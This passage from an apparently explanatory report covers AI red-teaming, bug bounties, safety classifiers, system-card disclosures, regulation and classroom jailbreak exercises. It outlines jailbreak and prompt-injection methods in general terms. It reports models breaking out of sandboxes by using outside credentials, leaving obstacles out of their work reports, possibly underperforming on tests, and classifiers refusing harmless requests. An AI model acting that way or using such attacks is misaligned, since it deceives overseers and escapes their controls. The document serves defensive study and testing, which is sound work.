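The tester then rates the finding's severity, for example on the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, and reports it privately to the developer. Under coordinated disclosure, she publishes it only after an agreed time or a fix. The developer's staff triage the report, checking whether it is new and in scope and deciding which team should handle it. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between their two programmes.

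The library's report might not get past triage, because Anthropic states that it does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, and it publishes its own system prompts. The library itself would then have to fix the chatbot by removing the word from the system prompt.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a more serious finding, from report to retest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone.

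To judge how serious the bypass was, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI, the American government institute, tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model became available again the next day.

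This is Anthropic's own account, and it gives no success rate for variations on the technique. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but does not say how many.

### Who can report, and what developers pay

Contracted testers report to the staff who hired them, and government institutes often deal with developers directly. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to important models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test the repairs. Other people mostly depend on public forms and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes.

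The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI's July 2026 announcement and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Google's terms come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

| Programme | What it rewards | Highest payment |
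|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 on a set of biosafety questions | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Google, AI products (2025) | Security flaws and abuse, but not jailbreaks | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports |

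Testers must apply to join either jailbreak programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's testers get free access to a version of its latest model with the current classifiers. They may say that they take part but may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

Anthropic's prizes grew from up to $15,000 in its first round to $25,000 in a later one, and OpenAI doubled its biology prize in July. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. When Anthropic set a similar goal in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. OpenAI now says it may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

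Developers keep most jailbreaks out of their public programmes for several reasons. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same flaw, and the number of possible jailbreaks may be unlimited. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone can look up.

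These are good reasons not to pay for every prompt that makes a chatbot swear. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is much weaker when the chatbot helps with a weapon, because the victims would be other people. The private biology programmes cover some of these cases, but they leave out serious jailbreaks in most other subjects.

### Legal protection and shared reports

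Outsiders who test a model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of service and lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered these testers comprehensive protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws modelled on computer security (described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025). Testers would fill in a standard flaw report to help developers reproduce and sort findings. They would also agree to avoid harming users, protect users' privacy and report responsibly. In return, developers would offer a "safe harbour" by promising not to sue testers or ban their accounts for testing in good faith. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a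 public record of what each had done.

Longpre says that testers currently either email a developer and hear nothing more, or publicise the flaw on social media, and that neither ensures a repair. A shared reporting centre would be useful because flaws often affect several models. For example, some of the prompt injections that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models.

By late 2026, parts of the proposal existed in some form. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop traces the idea to a 2022 US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a company that adopts the safe harbour promises not to take legal action against researchers, grants them a limited exemption from its terms of service and supports them against third-party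 claims. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only the company's own systems.

Shared reporting has made less progress. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale would let developers use common terms to describe cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic has agreed to take part in a US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Neither is a public record of AI model flaws and how they were repaired. Even a good record would help only if developers acted on it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to a known class for which defences already existed.

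There is also a safety reason for secrecy, since a published jailbreak can help attackers until every affected developer has fixed the flaw. But a permanent ban on discussing repaired flaws, like the one in Anthropic's bounty, prevents other developers and researchers from learning from those flaws.

### Repairing the model, the filters or the accounts

A developer can retrain the model on the attacks that testers found, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks. This can make the model more resistant, but the developer must then check that it has not lost other abilities or started refusing too many requests. A classifier is easier to replace because it is separate from the model. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Suspending an account stops attackers however they word their prompts, but usually only after some attempts, and they may open another account.

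*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for. Users may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, but not for help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests, with replies, and a program translates and rewords them and adds known kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, staff can change the constitution and generate new training data.

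One classifier checks the request, and another follows the reply as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. In simplified form, it stops the reply at the first token t for which:

p(harmful | y₁, …, y_t) > τ

Here y₁ to y_t are the tokens written so far, and τ is a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless replies.

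Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten harmful questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, some testers extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report initially looked like a success, but the cause was an error in the software around the classifier, which needed repair because it let testers receive some text after the classifier had flagged it.

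The prototype refused far too many legitimate requests for general use, so Anthropic built an improved version to block information about chemical weapons. On jailbreaks that the researchers had kept out of training, its classifiers raised the refusal rate from 14 to over 95 per cent. Refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing power. The bounty tested the prototype, so its result is not direct evidence that the improved version would have withstood the same testers' attacks.

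The Decoder reports that Anthropic opened a demonstration version of its classifier system to public attack from 3 to 10 February 2025. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* counts one fully successful human attack in more than 3,700 hours of testing. The institute later developed an automated attack that succeeded against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It told the companies before publication so that they could build defences.

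### The successor and the cost of refusals

Anthropic's own further testing had also uncovered two kinds of attack that the 2025 design could miss because it assessed replies separately from the requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an "exchange classifier" that fixes this by assessing the reply and the request together. The researchers then reduced the computation needed by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a larger one.

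Testers tried to get each version to answer eight harmful questions. The table shows how many jailbreaks got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Queries by testers | Jailbreaks found | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
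| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The time each jailbreak took is slightly stronger evidence of improvement. Four jailbreaks got the older system to answer all eight questions at half detail, taking 27 hours each on average, while the only one to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

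Some attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks on the older classifiers. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy even less.

The final version adds probes that read the model's activations. It uses less than a fortieth of the computing power of the first exchange classifier, which used about 50 per cent more than the older design. The final version therefore uses roughly one twenty-seventh of the older design's computing power. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unprotected model's.

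The final version flags 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million at the 2025 rate. If ten of the million requests were real attacks, at least 490 of the 500 flags would affect legitimate users. The two rates are only roughly comparable because Anthropic measured them at different times and on different systems.

A model that rarely refuses harmless requests in one subject may refuse them often in another. In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Attackers and defenders both look for software vulnerabilities, so a classifier often cannot distinguish them by the request alone. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which reduces the harm from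 mistaken blocks without eliminating it.

### Why one repair proves little about the next attack

Suppose the library's developer trains the chatbot to refuse the message that asked for a separate riddle for each letter. A tester repeats the message 300 times without success, so by the 3/n rule its success rate is probably below 1 per cent. She then asks for a crossword clue for each letter and gets the word six times in ten, which shows that the developer has repaired the example but not the class of failures it came from.

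The developer could instead block every message that mentions a letter. This would stop both attacks, but it would also block a borrower's question about a letter from the library. A retest therefore needs variations on the old attack, techniques that nobody used in making the repair, and harmless requests that resemble the attack.

Developers should also use different testers. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in nearly full detail, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

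Old attacks remain useful for testing after a developer closes a report, because a later update can undo the repair. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, tests each new model against every attack that has worked before. The programme, which has a commercial interest in such findings, had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 on file before the Amazon finding became public, and planned to retry them when the model returned. Blocking Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases would not by itself show that any of the 11 had stopped working.

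## What is published and who requires it

A developer that has retested a repair knows what its testers tried and what happened, but everyone else depends on what the developer and any outside testers publish. Business Standard noted in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. The public gets system cards, reports by institutes and other outside testers, academic papers and leaderboards. These sources cover different things, so a reader who wants to know how well a model resists attack usually needs more than one.

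### The newest system cards

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

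The table compares the two releases. The OpenAI column draws on SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), and the blogger thezvi's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The Anthropic column comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

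| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AISI, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design |
| Access | SecureBio had versions with and without the biological safeguards | Testers had the underlying model before release |
| Failures disclosed | Resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests; left known obstacles out of reports on its work | Used credentials or files from outside a weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios |
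| Changes reported | Stricter refusals of high-risk requests | 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 |
| Withheld | Names of products with unrepaired flaws | Direct access to Mythos, except for approved organisations |

There is less to compare for Google. According to Business Standard, Google tests its Gemini models with automated assessments and manual red teaming by specialists, and its documentation reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately. A content-safety score alone would not show how well Gemini resists attack.

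A tester's name on a card is also weak evidence by itself. The work by UK AISI and Irregular that thezvi describes measured what GPT-6.2 Astra could do in cybersecurity, not how well its safeguards held. Testers may also disagree. Sequitur Research found large improvements in the model's biological abilities, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, but ordinary differences between the tests could also explain the low scores.

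SecureBio's report is unusually informative because it describes the testing dates, the testers' access, a failure they found and how it was fixed. The group received the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. One early version had the system-level classifiers switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. This version rarely refused a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

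The versions with full production safeguards refused those requests throughout. The production results alone would not have revealed the underlying weakness, which an attacker who got past the classifiers could have exploited. The retest covered only the same task, so it provides little evidence about other requests.

OpenAI's response to the jailbreak regressions is harder to assess, because a stricter boundary makes the model refuse more requests whether or not it has become better at resisting disguised ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the new limits hinder some legitimate research and that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

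The drop in blocked requests for Fable 5.2 is ambiguous in the opposite way. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the classifiers have become more accurate. But a narrower policy or a change in what users ask could also reduce blocks, and readers can't tell which explanation is right from the number of blocks alone.

### Reading the figures in a card

Some of the most reassuring statements in system cards cover very little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 both state that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This covers only the highest severity grade, so it is compatible with the hundreds of harmful replies that Franco's automated attacks drew from Fable 5.1, most of which had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Anthropic is more candid elsewhere in the Opus 5.5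 card, which reports that the model, as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains its jailbreak tests in more detail. OpenAI ran the tests on the model without production safeguards. For the first test, attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, and half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. OpenAI reports the share of attacks refused, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The earlier models did worse, but the gap overstates the improvement because, as OpenAI points out, those models were expected to do worse against attacks aimed at them.

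In the second test, attackers adapted over several messages. When they had n attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

The card also reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. Readers can compare these two results because OpenAI reports them side by side. Comparing cards from different years is riskier. OpenAI warns that graders, datasets and policies change, and it has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too well on them.

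Within a month of publishing this card, OpenAI corrected some health results after finding an error in the set-up, removed a comparison plot and expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. The card's change log lists these revisions. Because a card can change after publication, anyone who cites a figure from it should give the date.

The amount of effort spent on testing is the easiest thing to publish and among the least informative. An OpenAI spokesperson said the red teaming of GPT-5 took about 5,000 hours, yet SC Media reported in 2025 that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single processor. UK AISI's result is much more useful to a buyer than that figure. According to the security vendor Penligent, the same system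 card discloses that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

### Institutes, papers and leaderboards

Government institutes can publish results that a company might prefer to describe more gently. In December 2026, UK AISI reported on a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and had expected to defeat every model released that year. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). If the attempts were independent, the model's true success rate is very probably above 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12)).

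UK AISI stressed that these results show only the minimum the models can do. The tested models also lacked the guardrails of the public versions, so the report shows what an attacker could gain by getting past those guardrails, but not how hard that would be.

Academic papers usually explain their methods in the most detail. Franco's paper, for example, used an open-source tool, so others can run the same kinds of attack on a newer model. But papers often appear after the tested model has a successor. Leaderboards are faster and apply the same test to many models, so they are better than system cards for comparing models. Gray Swan lets anyone examine and reuse the results in its tracker but keeps the test items private, so outsiders can check its calculations more easily than its judgement of what counts as a failure.

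### How much detail to publish

Suppose the library publishes the exact message that makes its treasure hunt chatbot reveal the secret word. Other libraries with the same chatbot can test their own systems the same day, researchers can check the reported success rate, and the developer has a reason to fix the flaw quickly. However, any child in the hunt can also read the message and use it to get the word.

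How long to delay publishing an attack depends largely on how quickly a fix can reach users. A company that runs its model on its own servers can install a new classifier for everyone at once, so a short delay removes much of the danger from that attack. With an open-weight model, people may keep using copies that no developer can update, so waiting for a complete fix could delay publication indefinitely. The case for publication is stronger if attackers probably know the technique already, because secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

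Developers and testers use several compromises:

- **Delay.** SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and published its summary on 2 December, after OpenAI had changed the model. Readers learn about the failure, but only once the launch is over.
- **Redaction.** Irregular's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra uncovered unknown flaws in widely used software. One let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae reports that disclosure to the makers is still under way, and the public account does not name the system.
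- **Aggregate rates.** In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives the share of adversarial prompts that the model refused in biology, violence and cybersecurity. A percentage arms nobody, but a reader cannot rerun it or see how serious the failures were.
- **Private sharing.** Amazon, which develops its own models, reported its bypass of Fable 5 in June, but the US government soon learned of the report.

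Outside testers can see far more than the public. OpenAI has given UK AISI access to prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual protections so that the institute could attack the others. Publishing all of this would greatly help attackers, but keeping it private means the public has to trust the institute's judgement as well as the company's.

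### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure and leave the choice of tests largely to the developer.

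| Law | Adversarial testing | Publication | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required for models with systemic risk | The Act requires documentation for regulators; Code signatories publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | Serious incidents without undue delay; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days by type of harm |
| California, SB 53 | Not prescribed | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
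| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Not prescribed | Large developers publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours |

The Code also has stricter rules than the Act on independent testing. Signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none.

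In California, a large developer's report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third parties took part. A company could meet this requirement without publishing any figures like those from SecureBio or UK AISI. It may also remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Companies that publish model cards voluntarily do not have to disclose such omissions.

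The incident rules will not produce a public list of jailbreaks. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A researcher's successful jailbreak would not usually qualify. Even the break-ins during Anthropic's cyber evaluations might not have qualified, since nobody was hurt. The state is due to publish only anonymised, combined information about the reports it receives.

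Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Their value for adversarial testing will depend on whether auditors try to break the safeguards or mainly check that a company has followed its own procedures. An auditor who mainly checks procedures could confirm that a developer ran every red-teaming exercise it had promised without learning how well the exercises tested the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

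In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company could see failed tests, unreleased models and arguments over whether a fix is good enough. Testers who receive a nearly finished model, as SecureBio did 22 days before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, see much less.

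The clearest sign so far of what such access could yield is about the speed of AI research rather than jailbreaks. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The blogger thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, given this estimate, Anthropic can't be confident that Mythos 5.2 stays below the company's threshold for such acceleration. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, which partly supports Anthropic's position, although thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

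An outside body published a figure that readers could use to challenge the company's assessment. It is less clear how much the September pledge contributed to this, because METR had already tested Fable 5.1 before its release on 1 September and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. The pledge is also voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can end the arrangement unless a contract or law prevents it.

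### Is it "security theater"?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made the charge of "security theater" in 2024, when developers disclosed very different amounts about their exercises. Majumdar and colleagues propose a more practical test. A company should track the problems that red teamers find, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. They write that red teaming without these steps becomes "merely a performative exercise".

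By that standard, the biological testing of GPT-6.2 Astra was not done for show. Outside testers found a specific failure, OpenAI changed the model, and the same testers repeated the test and published the result. OpenAI also tightened the model's refusals after its own tests, which made the model less useful to paying customers, and a company would have little reason to do that just for appearances.

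The GPT-5.6 case is more awkward for defenders of current practice. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI kept blocking them and then released the model while the institute still expected to find more. The tests clearly led to fixes, but readers can judge whether the tests could have stopped the launch only if a developer states in advance which result would make it wait.

The charge is also still fair when a company publishes only the hours its testers worked or the names of the organisations it invited. Most detailed disclosures concern biology and cybersecurity, where developers fear catastrophic harm and institutes have concentrated their experts. A school choosing a chatbot may care more about manipulation, bias or bad advice to a distressed pupil. It may find a score for those subjects in the system card, but is much less likely to find an outside tester's account of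 what failed and what the developer changed.

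## Red-teaming exercises in schools, universities and workplaces

A school that cannot find such an account could ask its own students to attack the chatbot. They would probably miss much of what professional testers find, but the exercise would also be a lesson. A company would be pleased if nobody could break its model, but a lesson in which every attack failed would be dull, so a teacher needs a chatbot with flaws that students can find.

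Teachers and workplace trainers mostly use four formats, and some exercises combine them.

| Format | What learners do | What they produce | How the work is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice chatbot | Try to make a chatbot break a rule or reveal something | A log of attempts, sometimes with a reflection | Success, a quiz, a survey or the quality of the log |
| Bias audit | Vary ordinary inputs and compare the outputs | A worksheet and a report on who could be harmed | The reasoning in the report |
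| Staged game | Pass levels of increasing difficulty, and in some games repair the system | A password or a working repair | Software checks the result |
| Table discussion | Decide what the people in a scenario should do | A decision with reasons | A facilitator and the group question the reasons |

### Attacking a practice chatbot

Thomas Heverin teaches cybersecurity at the Baldwin School, a girls' school in Pennsylvania. From late September to early November 2025, the 12 students in his elective, all in grades 10 to 12, tried to get language models to write things that the models' safeguards should block. In *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*, Heverin calls these attacks prompt injections, though the usual term is jailbreaks.

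The students and their parents first signed permission forms that allowed any student to opt out of the study without penalty. Heverin then demonstrated some techniques and gave the class access to the Workers AI Playground, a platform where users can chat with several language models. The students recorded their attempts in Google Sheets, noting the prompt, its type and whether it worked. In Heverin's examples, they were trying to get code for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what somebody types. At first the students asked for it directly. Over the following weeks they invented characters, hid the request among harmless ones and compared how different models responded to the same prompt. They also wrote reflections, and Heverin interviewed them at the end.

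A ten-question survey measured the 12 students' confidence before and after the project. Their average rating for whether they could successfully test a prompt injection rose from 1.08 to 4.75, apparently on a scale of 1 to 5. If all 12 answered, 11 chose the lowest answer at the start and one chose the next. Their average rating for describing the types of attack that work started at 1.00, the lowest possible.

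After weeks of practice, the students felt able to do something they had probably never tried before the class. There was no comparison class, so a few lectures might also have raised the averages, though perhaps by less. According to the logs, the students got past some safeguards, which is better evidence of skill than a survey, but Heverin gives no success rate. He also notes that the class was small, that some students had used language models much more than others, and that his authority as their teacher may have influenced what they wrote.

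In an interview published by OpenAI, Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, describes an assignment called Hack Your Grade. Her students talk to a chatbot that she has instructed not to give A's, and the final grade it gives them is their real grade for the assignment. A student who asks for an A may get a 75, then a 78 after some arguing. Some students told the chatbot how hard they had worked, or just kept asking. Others gave it a different role or had it process a sum that came to a higher grade. Bent built the app on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and says the system prompt and the learning goal were the most important part.

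The real grade gives students a reason to care, but it measures whether they succeeded, not whether they understood why. Two students can send the same message and get different grades by chance. If a trick works one time in ten, a student who tries it twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of getting an A, while one who understands the trick but stops after three tries will probably not get one. Bent reports that students found the assignment fun and said it helped them think like a hacker. The interview has no data on what they learned, and OpenAI, which supplies the model, edited it.

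In January 2026, the teachers of a graduate cybersecurity course published the results of a two-week pilot module with 16 students. They built a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, and ran it on local open-source models. The students attacked the model's safeguards and the privacy of its data. The module covered prompt injection, jailbreaking and model inversion, which is inferring a model's training data from its outputs. Attacks on a local system do not reach a company's servers, so students can try them without risking the suspension of an account.

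The students averaged 88 per cent on a quiz after the module, and 90 per cent reported that they had become more confident. Ninety per cent of 16 students is 14.4, so either the teachers rounded the figure or some students did not answer. The quiz tested knowledge rather than just confidence, but a score from the end of the module does not show how much the students already knew at the start.

### Auditing a model for bias

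In an audit, learners look for patterns in what a system produces from ordinary inputs, so they don't have to defeat any safeguards. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, ran two-hour workshops for 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The teenagers tested DeepAI, which generates images from text, and Google's image search and search suggestions, but no chatbots.

The researchers asked the participants to "break" each system by getting it to produce something they considered wrong, disagreed with or thought could harm people. On a printed worksheet, the participants wrote what they had entered, what they observed, and whether they had broken the system ("yes", "no" or "unsure"). They then had a 15-minute lesson on bias, followed by a second, shorter round. Finally, they used a tool that shows the images from two prompts side by side, and filled in a report. In the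 report, they rated the harm from 1 to 5, chose the emotions they felt, and explained why the output was harmful, who it could harm and how to improve it.

The teenagers often tested subjects they knew well. One who crochets noticed that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks spotted the wrong species. An adult red team might have missed both. The participants marked 32 worksheet entries "yes", and the researchers agreed with their reasoning in every case.

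After the lesson, the participants looked for different things:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| Inputs that checked a fact | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Problems found that were harmful bias | 34.5% | 69.7% |
| Problems found that were misinformation | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Problems found that were technical limitations | 21.8% | 6.1% |

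Solyst and colleagues take this as evidence that the participants had begun to see AI as part of society and not just as a technical system. But the examples in the lesson were all about bias, so the participants may have just looked for more of the same. Nobody did the second round without the lesson, so the lesson's effect is hard to separate from that of practice. The shares of misinformation and technical faults also fell, and the researchers say that problems involving identity are not necessarily more important than others. A teacher who wants a broad audit would probably do better with a wider range of examples.

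### Games with levels

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to get a secret password out of a chatbot. Lakera, an AI security company, runs the game and also uses it for research. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 attacks from the game, labelled by whether the player extracted the password rather than whether the message looked malicious.

Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) mention in *Hacc-Man* that the game Gandalf has eight levels of increasing difficulty. They put their own game online and in a 1980s-style arcade cabinet. Players choose one of six chatbots and try, for example, to make a children's storyteller swear or a car dealer give away a car. A help button reveals the chatbot's system prompt, which users normally cannot see. The software declares a win when the chatbot produces one of the answers that the designers stored in advance.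 This works well for detecting swear words but less well for detecting the offer of a free car, which a chatbot could phrase in ways the designers did not anticipate.

GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* describes the third season of the company's Secure Code Game, in which players both break and repair systems. Games that include only the attack can leave players thinking that breaking a system is the whole job. In each of six challenges, the player gets a model to expose a hidden secret, then changes the code and the system prompt so that the same attacks no longer work. The chatbot must still function afterwards, so a player cannot win by making it refuse everything. The challenges cover system prompts, input filters, output checks, and having the model check its own answers. Players use a browser-based code editor and need no special equipment, but they must be able to read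 code.

The season grew out of HackMerlin, a game by the developer Bartosz Gałek in which players question a wizard and type the password into a separate box. The box avoids much of the trouble that automatic judges have with hints and lists, because a player who gets a good hint can work out the password and enter it, while one who gets a list of fifty words still has to find the right one. Gałek could adjust or switch off the default safeguards of HackMerlin's model. GitHub kept them on in its game to make it more realistic, and lets players switch between models and compare them. More than 10,000 developers had played the first two seasons. GitHub quotes several who found the game useful, but does not report whether they went on to write safer code. *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar platform for security professionals,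 researchers and educators, where users carry out attacks and are then guided through defending against them.

Games for younger players often target simpler systems than language models. In *Breakable Machine*, children aged 10 to 15 change their appearance or surroundings until an image classifier confidently mislabels them. The game then shows which parts of the picture influenced the classifier, and a shared leaderboard lets the class compare strategies.

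*AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuralFortify, a browser-based platform for grades 6 to 8. In one of its games, players reword a real scam message until a filter lets it through. They then judge messages themselves, compare their verdicts with the filter's, and set the threshold at which it flags a message. Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed scams. When Yocam and colleagues tried a similar filter on 1,673 messages, a low threshold produced 15 false alarms and missed 18 scams, while a high one produced 2 false alarms and missed 36. In the other game, players who have defended an image classifier face a second attack that adapts to their defence. Yocam and colleagues offer the platform as proof that such lessons are possible and have collected no data on learners.

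### Discussing a scenario at a table

In a tabletop exercise, people usually talk through an imaginary situation without touching a real system, but *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) uses the term for a more hands-on workshop. Columbia University's Technology & Democracy Initiative and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the workshop at the TrustCon 2025 conference. The participants were adults, including trust and safety practitioners, academics and regulators. The Integrity Institute, whose members include Weedon and colleagues, later republished their account.

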